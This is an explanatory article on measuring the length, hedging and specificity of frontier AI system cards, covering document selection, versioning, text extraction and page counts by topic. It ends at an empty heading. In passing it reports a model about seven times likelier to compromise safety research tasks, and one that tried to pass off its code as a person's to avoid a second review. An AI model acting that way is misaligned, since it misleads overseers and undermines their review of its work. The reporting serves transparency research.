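# Measuring length, hedging and specificity in frontier AI system cards over time

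## What system cards are and why people measure their wording

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes when it releases a new model or product. It describes how the developer tested the model, what risks the tests found, what safeguards the developer added and why it judged the release acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish such documents for their most capable models, though some developers call theirs model cards. Some now run to several hundred pages, and readers disagree about whether the added length makes them more informative. One way to investigate is to measure how long the text is, how often the writers qualify their claims, and how much of it a reader could check.

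### From two pages to three hundred

System cards grew out of a much shorter document, the model card. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers release each trained model with a record of one to two pages. They worried that companies had put face recognition and similar tools into use before anyone noticed that the tools failed far more often on some groups of people, such as darker-skinned women. The proposed card had nine sections, from basic details and intended use through to caveats, and its core was a set of test results broken down by group. Developers could fill one in without revealing proprietary training techniques.

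Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) brought the newer term into use and announced a prototype card on how Instagram ranks the posts in a person's feed. Meta reasoned that products combine several models with ordinary software and human decisions, so a card for one model leaves out most of what a user meets. The same image classifier might help remove harmful posts in one system and recommend videos in another. Meta noted that writing for the general public was hard because adding or deleting a single word could invalidate a technical explanation. It later published 22 cards about ranking on Facebook and Instagram. Those cards explain a running product to its users and have little in common with the release reports now usually called system cards.

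OpenAI gave the term "system card" its present meaning. In April 2022 it gave a small group of trusted users access to its image generator DALL·E 2, according to its *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022). The release came with a document titled "Risks and Limitations", which OpenAI filed under the name "system-card". A press report in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, quotes OpenAI's admission in that document that even a harmless preview could prompt others to invest more in the technology.

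OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* followed in March 2023. OpenAI said that model cards and system cards had inspired it, and said so again that October in the *DALL·E 3 System Card*. OpenAI had engaged more than 50 outside experts to look for problems in GPT-4, and the card covered twelve areas of risk, including weapons, privacy and overreliance. It compared an early version of the model with the released version to show what the safeguards changed. OpenAI also said that the card was not comprehensive and that the examples were "cherry picked" to illustrate particular harms.

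The cards of 2026 are much longer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, came out on June 9 and has 319 pages, about 160 times the upper limit that Mitchell and colleagues had in mind. Nearly 120 of those pages assess alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends. Another 56 cover capability tests, and 34 cover the model's possible welfare, which was not among OpenAI's twelve areas in 2023.

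### Who writes them and who relies on them

Developers write their own system cards. Samadi, in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*, describes this as an awkward middle position, because outsiders can use the cards for scrutiny but the organisations under scrutiny control the text. Outside testers do contribute to some cards, such as Anthropic's June card, which includes findings from METR, an independent evaluator, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can shape the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on their private information.

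Mitchell and colleagues imagined readers including software developers choosing a model, policymakers working out how it might fail, and people seeking a remedy after a model harmed them. Brundage and colleagues name users, insurers, investors and policymakers as the people who bear the consequences of AI systems but can see little of how they work. There is little evidence on how far any of these readers act on what they read. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 model cards on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, found that cards had a moderate effect on downloads. But those cards are short description pages, so the finding may not apply to an insurer or regulator reading 300 pages on a frontier model.

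The clearest decision that rests on a system card is whether to release the model. In June Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons, but acknowledged that this was a "much less clear judgment than for previous models". It released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards and gave a few vetted partners Mythos 5 without some of those safeguards.

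A single word can change the risk judgment in a system card. On June 25, Anthropic corrected its summary of the June card to describe the risk from misaligned behaviour as "very low" instead of "low", matching the body of the document. In September, it raised the rating from "very low" to "low" for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, citing increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Counting pages or hedges would miss both changes.

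### Length, hedging and specificity

Length is the number of words or pages. Hedging is the use of words that weaken the writer's commitment to a claim, such as "may" or "we believe". Specificity is the extent to which a statement gives names, numbers, methods and thresholds that a reader could check. Its opposite is boilerplate, wording so general that it could appear unchanged in many documents.

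Suppose a developer wants to report that its model refuses to write exploit code (software that takes advantage of a security flaw). Here are three invented ways to say this.

| Form | Sentence | Words | Hedges | Details to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | The model refused 188 of 200 requests for working exploit code in our May test. | 15 | None | Result, sample size, type of request, date |
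| Hedged | We believe the model may generally refuse requests for working exploit code in most settings. | 15 | "We believe", "may", "generally", "in most settings" | Type of request only |
| Boilerplate | Safety is central to our work, and we test our models rigorously before each release. | 15 | None | None |

All three sentences have fifteen words, so a word count cannot distinguish them. A hedge count does not identify the worst one either, because the boilerplate sentence has no more hedges than the specific one. A sentence can also be both hedged and specific. An example is "The model refused 188 of 200 requests, but our testers may have missed some methods of attack", which is probably the most useful sentence a careful tester could write.

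*AI System Disclosures* (2024), from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, compares two releases by Meta. For its first LLaMA language model, Meta listed training data by source, with 67% from CCNet, a filtered collection of web pages, and 4.5% from the code-sharing site GitHub. For Llama 2, it mentioned only a "new mix of data from publicly available sources", none of it from Meta's own products. The second description is less specific than the first, though it contains no hedging.

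In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources without human help, after a preliminary evaluation by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Both hedges are informative, since "probably" reflects that one evaluation of one version of a model cannot rule the ability out, and "yet" allows that later models might acquire it.

Hedging is not always a fault. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026), which examined tools that tell companies how the European Union's AI law applies to them, found hedges in 65% of the sentences in an average report. The researchers considered some of this hedging appropriate because compliance can depend on facts the tool does not have. Hedges also need to be counted carefully. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) counted "may" and "perhaps"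 separately from "however" and "although" because introducing a counterargument is different from weakening a claim.

### Why a longer card is hard to interpret

There is an innocent explanation for most of the growth. Models do more than they did in 2023, so there is more to test. Anthropic's June card has some 14 pages on whether the model can tell that it is being evaluated, which matters a great deal if developers base release decisions on test results. New legal reporting requirements could also add pages, whatever the developer's motives. Hedging may have increased because testers have learned how little they can conclude from a single test.

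One disclosure in the 319-page card worked roughly as disclosures should, despite the suspicion that length and qualification bury bad news. On June 10 Willison (2026) drew attention to a passage about a safeguard that made Claude less effective at requests to help build frontier language models, under a headline warning that users would never know it had happened. The passage was in section 1.5, around page 13. Within two days of the card's publication, Anthropic had changed the safeguard so that such requests go to another model, and had listed the change at the front of the card.

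Simula, a Norwegian research institute, makes a stronger case that system cards bury bad findings. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It concludes that Anthropic disclosed several declines in safety "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". The most serious came from the UK institute's tests, in which Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic's executive summary partly supports the criticism. Its first page mentions that responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had got worse, but the summary omits the sevenfold figure and describes the model's alignment as "roughly comparable" to that of its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Simula found similar declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, and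 it credited Anthropic with disclosing more than its competitors in some respects.

A long card can also hide nothing and still fail to support its conclusions. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist describes being discouraged by a 120-page Anthropic card full of statistics and methodology. The best defence nostalgebraist could offer for its conclusions was that Anthropic might have had other reasons it never wrote down.

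Length changes how even expert readers read system cards. Mowshowitz (2026), who has reviewed a long series of them, conceded in his June review, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, that a reader has to skip parts of a 319-page card. In September he took the same approach to a card of more than 200 pages in *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. In November, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, he explained that after so many reviews he concentrates on what is new, though he still disputed Anthropic's treatment of one autonomy risk under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here". This is a sensible way to spend limited time, but it means that a weak argument Anthropic carries over from one card to the next gets less attention each time.

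A raw count cannot show which of these explanations is right. NTIA complained that unstandardised documents make it hard to "distinguish obfuscation from unknowns", because a developer that omits a detail may be hiding it or may not have it. Brundage and colleagues go further and doubt that public information can reveal whether a company softened or withheld a negative finding. Accounting researchers have worked on the same problem in company reports for years. They and others look for patterns that the innocent explanation would not predict, such as vaguer wording in passages that report worse results.

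### The forecast that cards will get worse

In 2026 one commentator on AI safety argued that system cards, and the risk reports that developers publish alongside them, will get worse by default. One reason given was automation. Nobody relies on AI systems to write system cards as long as they are obviously bad at it, and relying on them will do no harm once they are good at it. In between, a hurried team may accept machine-written text that is just passable, so quality could fall before it recovers.

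The commentator also expects developers to rest more of their claims on private information, because they will have more technical secrets and will guard them more closely. Outsiders would then be able to check less, and would have less time to do it. But the main worry is that developers will have less incentive to be honest as models become more dangerous. A government that reads of a high risk in an honest card may step in and slow the company down, so a developer that wants to keep going would have reason to mislead its own government, foreign governments, the public and even its own staff.

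The commentator allows for some improvements but predicts they will not be enough. AI systems could rerun experiments and read far more test transcripts than people can. Developers may put more work into cards as the stakes rise, and governments and rival companies will have more reason to read them closely.

This argument is based on incentives rather than measurements, and the 2026 documents only partly fit it. Simula found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, which depended on internal testing frameworks or settings unavailable to the public, and that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about test data that leaked into training. Both findings fit the prediction about private information. But the commentator also expected developers to test earlier versions of a model instead of the one they release, whereas Anthropic stated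 in June that its evaluations used the final versions unless it noted otherwise. Anthropic also raised its own risk rating from "very low" to "low" in September, which a company intent on playing down risk would be unlikely to do. If the forecast is right, specificity should decline first. Length might keep rising, because passable machine-written text takes almost no effort to produce.

The commentator proposes that outsiders scrutinise the cards by checking whether each conclusion follows from its premises, looking for other explanations of the results, and asking the people who built a test what they think of how the developer used it. Proof that cards were getting worse would be useful even if it didn't lead to better cards, because readers would then trust them less.

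One caveat to the same argument is that a poor card is better than no card. If critics are harsher on a company that publishes a shoddy card than on one that publishes nothing, the first company has a reason to stop publishing, and everyone knows less. The suggested safeguard is to question rivals too. When a developer admits to an accident in training and explains unconvincingly why it was harmless, critics should dispute the explanation and also ask competitors that have said nothing whether the same thing happened to them. Ranking developers by their wording raises this problem, because a company without a card has no hedges to count.

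## Choosing which documents to compare

An average over published cards leaves out every developer without one, so the analyst should list releases first and then search for their cards. The analyst must then decide which documents count as the card, which version of each file to use and how to extract its text.

### Which releases belong on the list

The rule for choosing releases should not depend on whether they have system cards. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used such a rule to choose AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools and little supervision. It screened 95 candidates as of December 31, 2025 and kept 30. An agent had to be publicly available, need little human input and handle general tasks. It also had to be prominent, for example because people had searched for it at least 10,000 times or because its developer was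 worth at least $1 billion. Documentation was not a criterion. Only four of the 30 had a system card of their own: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. An analyst who began by collecting agent cards would have found the same four without learning that the other 26 agents had no card of their own.

Even that number depends on what counts as a card. Staufer and colleagues write in one passage that only two agents have a dedicated card, and in another that seven have cards covering catastrophic risks and misuse. Counting cards for the underlying models would raise the number much further, because nearly all the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

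Developers' own labels are a poor rule for choosing which models' cards to compare. On February 27, 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote in its GPT-4.5 card that "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model". Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI deleted the line hours later, for reasons that were unclear. An analyst who excluded every model its developer called non-frontier would have excluded GPT-4.5 based on the original card but not the revised one.

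The pages where developers list their cards can be incomplete too. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that logs edits to companies' published policies, recorded OpenAI removing links to several cards from its safety page and adding a "Load more" button, so a script that reads only the visible list would miss some. Willison linked directly to the PDF of Anthropic's May 2025 card because he could find no page for it on the company's site. The search method Zhu (2026) used for safety frameworks, which are developers' standing policies on dangerous capabilities, would also suit system cards. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu searched the developers' own pages first, then their announcements, then the Internet Archive, a public library of saved web pages. Zhu used third-party trackers only to find candidates and never assumed that a gap in version numbers meant a missing document.

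### Missing and late cards

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025 without a system card. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March. On April 9 Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, reported that it still had no card, a week after a spokesperson had told them that one was "forthcoming". They argued that Google had apparently broken pledges it made at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Google published a card later in April. OpenAI launched Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, in early February 2025, but OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) carries the date February 25.

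In such cases, an analyst's record depends on when the analyst looks. The Gemini card was missing on April 9 and late by May, and it now looks like any other card unless someone noted the delay. The data should therefore include the number of days between a model's release and its card, as well as the date of the search.

Leaving out models without cards distorts averages. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million models on Hugging Face, found cards for 67% of them. Those cards averaged 436 words, but the average falls to about 292 words per model if models without cards count as zero.

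There are only a dozen or so frontier developers, so one company can reverse a trend. Suppose three developers publish cards of 100, 100 and 10 pages, an average of 70. The next year the third developer publishes nothing and the other two change nothing. The average rises to 100, although readers now have less information. A short first card from a new developer would lower the average while adding information. The analyst can avoid both errors by following the same developers over time and by reporting, next to every average, the share of releases that have a card. Counting a missing card as zero works only for length, since a missing card has no hedging rate.

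Staufer and colleagues also distinguished three kinds of gap. They wrote "None found" when they could find no public information, "None" when they had confirmed that something did not exist, and "Not applicable" when the question did not fit the agent. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries but got substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents, so "None found" will often be the most that an outsider can say. The paper reports 227 "None found" entries out of 1,350, while the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports 198.

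### Which documents count as the card

It is easy to measure the wrong document. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* has a web page and a PDF with the same title, but the web page contains about 1,800 characters of text and the PDF about 68,000.

A single card may also cover several models. Anthropic described Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in one card of about 120 pages, although it released them under different safety standards. Its 319-page card of June 2026 covers only one model. The later card is about 2.7 times as long, but it has more than five times as many pages per model. The per-model comparison assumes an even split of the older card, whose welfare assessment covers only Opus 4. The simplest approach is to measure whole cards and record how many models each one covers.

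Short addenda make the series even more erratic. In August 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 with an addendum of about 22 pages that "supplements" the May card. If an analyst treats it as a full card, Anthropic's documentation seems to shrink by about four-fifths in three months. Addenda are common. In November 2026 the eight updates at the top of OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page were three system cards, three addenda, an "October 2026 update" for two models and a model card for an image classifier. Analysts should classify addenda as a separate type, link each one to its parent card, and exclude them from trend lines for full cards.

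Companion documents are harder to handle, because developers use them for material that would otherwise be in the card. In the Claude 4 card, Anthropic referred readers to a separate report for details of the new safeguards on Opus 4. In 2026 it also published Risk Reports. According to its June card, a Risk Report assesses the overall level of risk given all Anthropic's models and safeguards, and a system card discusses how one new model changes that assessment. The February 2026 Risk Report has appendices on monitoring and on the security of model weights (the files that contain the trained model), and another appendix that Anthropic redacted. Anthropic's Transparency Hub also has a short summary of each model. Google has published technical reports on its Gemini models separately from their model cards.

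An analyst who reads only the cards may therefore think a developer has cut material that it has moved to another document. If a developer moves ten pages on safeguards from its card to a risk report, the card becomes less specific, but the public can still read those pages, if less conveniently. Adding the companion documents to every card creates a different error, because a company-wide report would be counted once for each model. I would be wary of any result that depends on one of these choices, so I would run each measure on the card alone and again on everything the developer published about the release, counting each company-wide report once.

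 Zhu collected companion documents for the same reason, to tell a commitment that a developer had dropped from one that it had moved.

### Which version of the file

The cover of the Claude 4 card is still dated May 2025, but Anthropic has edited the file at least twice since. On July 16, 2025, it added a footnote and fixed some punctuation. On September 2, it replaced incorrect results for a coding test called Claude Code Impossible Tasks. It had already published the correct results in the Opus 4.1 addendum on August 5, so for four weeks the two documents gave different results.

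Some edits are larger. On November 24, 2025, the day it released Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic replaced a figure in the card, corrected its account of the benchmark data it had trained on and added a section on another evaluation. According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI updated its GPT-5.5 card the day after publication to add information about safeguards for developers who build on the model. A card downloaded at launch can therefore differ in length and content from the version available a week later.

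Anthropic lists such changes in a changelog, but an analyst cannot count on every developer to do so. An analyst can instead save a dated copy on release day and at regular intervals afterward, and compute a checksum for each. A checksum is a short string calculated from a file's contents, usually with the SHA-256 formula. Changing one character in the file gives a completely different string, so two people can confirm that they measured the same document by comparing 64 characters. Zhu did this for safety frameworks and found nine files that developers had replaced without a new version label. Saved copies also remain available if a developer withdraws a document. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework has a changelog covering four versions, but Zhu could not check it because the three earlier versions were unobtainable.

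A new checksum shows that a file has changed, but someone has to read the differences to see whether the findings changed too. ConductAtlas saved copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 card on July 8 and July 14, 2026 and counted 251 modified sentences between them. The edits were a new changelog and adjustments to spacing, punctuation and page breaks, with no apparent change to the findings.

The first public version of each card is the fairest choice for measuring a trend over time, because developers have had longer to correct older cards. The latest version is better for looking up a test result.

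### Getting the text out

In February 2025, The Verge quoted OpenAI's statement in the GPT-4.5 card that the model "does not introduce 7 net-new frontier capabilities". The 7 was a page number. The sentence ran across a page break, and copying the text from the PDF put the number in the middle of it. A program that scores specificity by counting numbers would have counted the 7 as an extra detail.

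Extraction errors can also look like edits. In *Artifact of a Superseded Extractor* (2026), ConductAtlas withdrew a change it had recorded in the GPT-5.5 card a month earlier. Its old software had treated page titles, navigation links and lists of related articles as part of the document. When ConductAtlas ran its new software on both saved copies, the text was identical.

Converting a card to text can change its measured length substantially. A third-party text copy of Anthropic's June 2026 card has about 517,000 characters, while text from a later PDF of the same card has about 582,000. Anthropic made only small edits between the two versions, so nearly all of the 13% difference comes from the conversion. For example, the text copy omits the contents list, which takes up seven pages in the PDF.

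Several parts of a card need separate handling:

- **Tables** come out as rows of numbers cut off from their column headings. They rarely contain full stops, so software that splits text into sentences may join a whole table to the next paragraph and report one enormous sentence.
- **Footnotes** land in the middle of the page. In text from the Claude 4 card, the second footnote comes before the first, and a footnote mark sticks to the end of a word to make "harmless1".
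- **Figures** may leave nothing behind except a caption. On June 11, 2026 Anthropic corrected the model's name on figures in three sections of its card, an edit that a text comparison would miss if the labels were part of an image.
- **Transcripts and sample prompts** contain words that the developer did not write. If a model says "perhaps" 40 times in an interview about its welfare, those hedges belong to the model.
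- **Appendices** can be mostly data. The June card ends with question-by-question interview results and a blocklist for one benchmark.
- **Web pages** have no page numbers. OpenAI has published the Deep Research card both as a PDF and as a web page, so words are a safer unit than pages, and section headings are a safer way to cite a passage.

Faulty PDFs can also distort measurements. In one Microsoft framework, Zhu found "thresh" where the text should have read "threshold", an error that would make a search for "threshold" miss that instance. In an OpenAI framework, the same claim came out twice because the file contained a hidden duplicate, which would inflate the word count.

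The analyst should extract text from every card with the same version of the same tool, keep the original files, and re-extract every card if the tool changes. Checking a few pages of each card's extracted text against the original by eye will catch most of the errors above.

### What to record for each document

The entries on the right show how the Claude 4 card would look in such a record.

| Item | Example |
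|---|---|
| Developer and models | Anthropic; Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Release date, card date and delay | May 22, 2025 for both; no delay |
| Status | Found (other codes: late, none found, confirmed none, not applicable) |
| Type | Full card (other codes: addendum, update, summary page) |
| Companion documents | Safeguards report, May 2025; Opus 4.1 addendum, August 2025 |
| Version | September 2, 2025 edit; earlier versions from May and July |
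| Saved copy | Web address, download date and SHA-256 checksum, for each version |
| Extraction | Name and version of the tool; date; pages compared by eye |
| Parts tagged or left out | Contents list, changelog, tables, footnotes, sample prompts, model output, appendices |

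## Measuring length

Length is the easiest property of a system card to measure, but the result depends on the unit and on what the analyst counts as part of the card. A total can also mislead unless the analyst breaks it down by topic. For example, Anthropic's September 2026 card is about a third shorter than its June card, but two-thirds of the reduction comes from one section.

### Pages, words, characters and file size

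Most analysts report pages, because anyone can check a page count by opening the file. Page counts are a good measure of length while a developer keeps the same layout. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has about 582,000 characters of text, or 1,840 per page. The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has about 392,000, or 1,850 per page. The later card is 33% shorter in both pages and characters.

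Page counts are less reliable for comparing developers. Meta publishes its Llama 4 card as a web page, which has no fixed page count. Counts of the same PDF can also differ. Willison counted 120 pages in Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, while another analysis counted 122. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, reported that the June 2026 card had 319 pages at launch, but the last numbered page in the June 25 version is 317. Formatting corrections or unnumbered pages could explain the gap. A two-page difference hardly matters in a card of that size, but it would be more than a tenth of a 17-page card.

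Counting words avoids the problem of layout but requires rules about what to include. *What's documented in AI?*, the study of 32,000 Hugging Face cards, removed tables, code, links and images before counting. That suits short description pages, but it would remove most of the test results from a system card. If tables are included, each number counts as a word, and a card can grow by thousands of words when a developer tests one more model on the same benchmarks. It is safest to report separate word counts for running prose and tables.

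Counting characters doesn't require a rule for where words begin and end, so character counts are useful for checking whether two conversions of the same PDF agree. At roughly six characters per word, including the space, the June card has about 97,000 words. That estimate is a little high because text extracted from the PDF can include each heading three times, in the contents list, above its section and in the file's bookmarks.

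File size is nearly useless for measuring a card's length. The June card's PDF is about 26 megabytes, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, which archives the document. Its text would fit in about 0.6 megabytes. Images, fonts and formatting account for nearly all the rest, so a developer could halve the file by compressing its charts without changing a word.

### Shares by topic

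A card's total length combines material with different purposes. For example, the June card's 56 pages of capability results mainly show customers what the model can do. An analyst measuring how much a developer reports about danger needs to count those pages separately.

The contents list is enough for a first estimate of a section's length. In the June card, the alignment section starts on page 98 and the next section on page 217, so alignment takes up 119 of the 317 pages, or 38%. Leaving out the 22 pages of front matter and appendices raises the share to 40%. Either way of counting is fine if the analyst uses it for every card.

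The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, made this kind of count for several companies in the July 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, which grades AI developers on their safety practices. It recorded the length of each company's card and the number of pages on frontier-risk tests, which check whether a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, automate AI research or evade oversight.

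| Developer and models | Total pages | Frontier-risk pages | Share | Rank by total | Rank by share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 122 | 36 | 30% | 1 | 3 |
| OpenAI: o3 and o4-mini | 31.5 | 16 | 51% | 2 | 1 |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 | 8 | 47% | 3 | 2 |
| Meta: Llama 4 Maverick | 14.5 | 1 | 7% | 4 | 4 |

Anthropic's card is almost four times as long as OpenAI's, but a smaller share of its pages covers frontier risks. Meta's card is nearly as long as Google's but has an eighth as many pages on those risks. The institute also looked at three companies without a comparable card. DeepSeek's technical report on its R1 model had 22 pages, more than Google's or Meta's card, but no pages on safety tests. Zhipu's report on GLM-4 had 12.5 pages, one on safety. The institute found no card for xAI's Grok 3.

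The table's ranking by share depends on how alignment tests are classified. The institute listed Anthropic's 29-page alignment assessment under "Other", outside the 36 pages it counted, but Google's eight pages include its tests for deceptive behaviour. Counting the 29 pages raises Anthropic's share to 53%. Adding two more OpenAI pages, on deception tests by the outside evaluator Apollo Research, raises OpenAI's share to 57%. With both changes, OpenAI stays first and Anthropic moves from third to second.

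Small counting errors also matter more for short cards. One page more or less changes Google's share by six percentage points and Anthropic's by less than one. The institute counted pages 8 to 16 of Google's card as eight pages rather than nine, perhaps because some were only partly full. Counting the words in each section would avoid this problem.

Counting companion documents could also change how the cards compare in length. Google's card linked to a 45-page paper on tests of stealth and situational awareness, more than twice as long as the card. Anthropic published a separate 25-page report on its safeguards for Opus 4.

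### Anthropic's cards since 2024

Anthropic's cards have grown much longer. *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026), by the software-testing consultancy Workroom Productions, found six pages of assessment and benchmarks in the June 2024 card for Claude 3.5 and more than 200 in the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. Willison described the Claude 4 card as nearly three times as long as the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, which implies that the earlier card had a little over 40 pages.

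The section counts below come from tables of contents and readers' tallies. "Dangerous capabilities" combines the sections on cybersecurity and on the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework. The Claude 4 card reported both together, while later cards separate them.

| Card | Date | Total pages | Alignment | Dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | just over 40 | not counted | not counted |
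| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 122 | 29 (24%) | 36 (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 147 | 65 (44%) | 39 (27%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 244 | not counted | not counted |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 317 | 119 (38%) | 54 (17%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 212 | 49 (23%) | 45 (21%) |

From May 2025 to June 2026, the number of pages on dangerous capabilities in Anthropic's system cards rose from 36 to 54, while their share of the card fell from 30% to 17%. Someone could accurately quote the page counts to show that Anthropic was reporting more about these risks, or the shares to show that it was burying them. Page count is the better guide to how much a reader can learn about a topic, and share is the better guide to how hard the topic is to find in the card.

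Anthropic's June 2026 card is 170 pages longer than its Sonnet 4.5 card. Of the added pages, 56 (a third) report capability results, which are unrelated to safety testing and had no section in the earlier card. Another 54 are on alignment and 25 are on the model's possible welfare, a section that grew from 9 pages to 34. The framework section grew by 17 pages, and the cybersecurity section shrank by two.

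Part of the alignment section's growth comes from reclassifying honesty material. The Sonnet 4.5 card had a separate five-page section on honesty, whereas the June card puts 11 pages of honesty tests inside the alignment section. Before comparing sections across cards, an analyst should assign every subsection to one topic from a fixed list, whatever its heading.

The person who tallied the Sonnet 4.5 card noticed that one part of the alignment section, on what researchers found by examining the model's internal workings, ran to 26 pages, longer than any other whole section. The tally puts the alignment section on pages 49 to 113, but the institute's next index cites pages 50 to 114. Both ranges are the same length, so one probably used the printed page numbers and the other the position in the file. Anyone combining counts from different people needs to check which numbering each used.

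The September 2026 card reversed the trend. It is 105 pages shorter than the June card, and 70 of those pages came out of the alignment section. The section on the model's internal workings went from 20 pages to four. In June, Anthropic used six pages to describe five cases in which the model fell short of a human researcher, including one where it tried to pass off its code as a person's to avoid a second review. The equivalent passage in September takes about a page. The sections on agentic safety and cybersecurity each grew by two pages.

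Some of the missing material may have moved to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which has a chapter on misalignment that runs from page 17 to past page 80. It describes how Anthropic monitors its own use of its models. The September card refers readers to this report for the reasons behind its higher risk rating. Fable 5.1 is also an update to an existing model, so its card had less to introduce. To find out whether readers lost anything, an analyst would have to trace each subsection that disappeared from the June card.

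### Other developers' cards

In its winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute cited the pages where each company described its tests but no longer gave total lengths. Readers therefore cannot calculate shares from this edition alone, but they can compare the page ranges directly by topic. The table counts every page in each range, including pages where two topics meet.

| Topic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
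|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | 12 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Automated AI research | 12 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Scheming and misalignment | 65 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The gap in pages between Anthropic and OpenAI is mostly in scheming and misalignment, where Anthropic has about eleven times as many. On the first three topics, Anthropic has 39 pages and OpenAI has 23. An analyst who compared only totals might conclude that Anthropic tests everything several times more thoroughly, when the difference on biology or cybersecurity is much smaller.

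Google published more than the table shows. The institute found further detail on cybersecurity and AI research in the Gemini 2.5 technical report, and on deceptive behaviour in a separate paper. Meta is not in the table because the institute cited no pages for it. The institute reported that the Llama 4 card mentioned tests on biological and chemical weapons but gave no details of their scope or method. xAI's Grok 4 card covered every topic in the table except automated AI research, all on pages 4 to 6.

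### Model cards on Hugging Face

Frontier developers publish too few cards to show how documentation changes across the industry, but Hugging Face has enough for statistical analysis. *What's documented in AI?*, by Liang and colleagues, is the usual starting point and covers all 74,970 models on the site as of October 1, 2022. Of these, 32,111 (43%) had a card, and those models accounted for 90.5% of all downloads.

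In 2022, the average model card had 191 words, excluding tables, code, links and images. Cards for the 1,000 most downloaded models averaged 384 words, and cards for the top 100 averaged 521. Fable 5's card has an estimated 97,000 words, roughly 500 times the 2022 average, but that count includes tables.

The researchers also checked which parts of a standard card people had filled in. They searched headings and text for keywords, such as "CO2" for the section on environmental impact. This method assigned about 90% of sections to a category.

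| Section | All cards | Top 100 cards |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most cards described how the model had been trained, but few covered how well it worked or where it failed. After adjustment for the type of model, the share of cards with a training section rose by about 0.2 percentage points a week. The share with a limitations section fell by 0.28 points a week, which would come to about 15 points over a year. Sections on evaluation, uses and citation also became less common.

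The researchers interpreted this as a growing reluctance to discuss limitations. Another explanation is that the people posting models changed. The number of models on the site was doubling every 22 weeks, so newcomers with hobby projects could have lowered the average even if everyone who had written about limitations kept doing so. The analysis adjusted for the type of model but not for who posted it.

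Of the 639 sections on environmental impact, 542 came from two tools that fill in a template automatically when they build a model. Those sections made the cards longer and gave readers a real figure for emissions, but they aren't evidence that the person posting the model had thought about the subject.

The study also tested whether people use better-documented models more. A Hugging Face employee wrote cards averaging about 600 words for 42 popular models whose existing cards had at most 100 words or did not exist. The researchers compared downloads in the three weeks before and after the new cards were added with downloads of 92 similar models whose cards were left alone. In the first batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, no more than in the comparison group. The researchers suggested that the Thanksgiving holiday might have hidden an effect. In the second batch, of 16 models, weekly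 downloads rose by 29%, while the comparison group's did not change significantly. The evidence that better cards attract users thus rests on 16 models, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of length from that of content, because the new cards had more of both.

Cards on Hugging Face have since become longer and more common. The average, with missing cards counted as zero words, rose from about 82 words per model in 2022 to about 292 in the 2025 study of two million models. The comparison is rough because a study that left tables and code in the text would get higher counts than one that removed them. Other researchers have begun to compare the headings and word statistics of Hugging Face cards with draft templates for documenting AI models. This comes closer to measuring whether a card covers the expected subjects, which word counts alone cannot show.

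### Does length track information?

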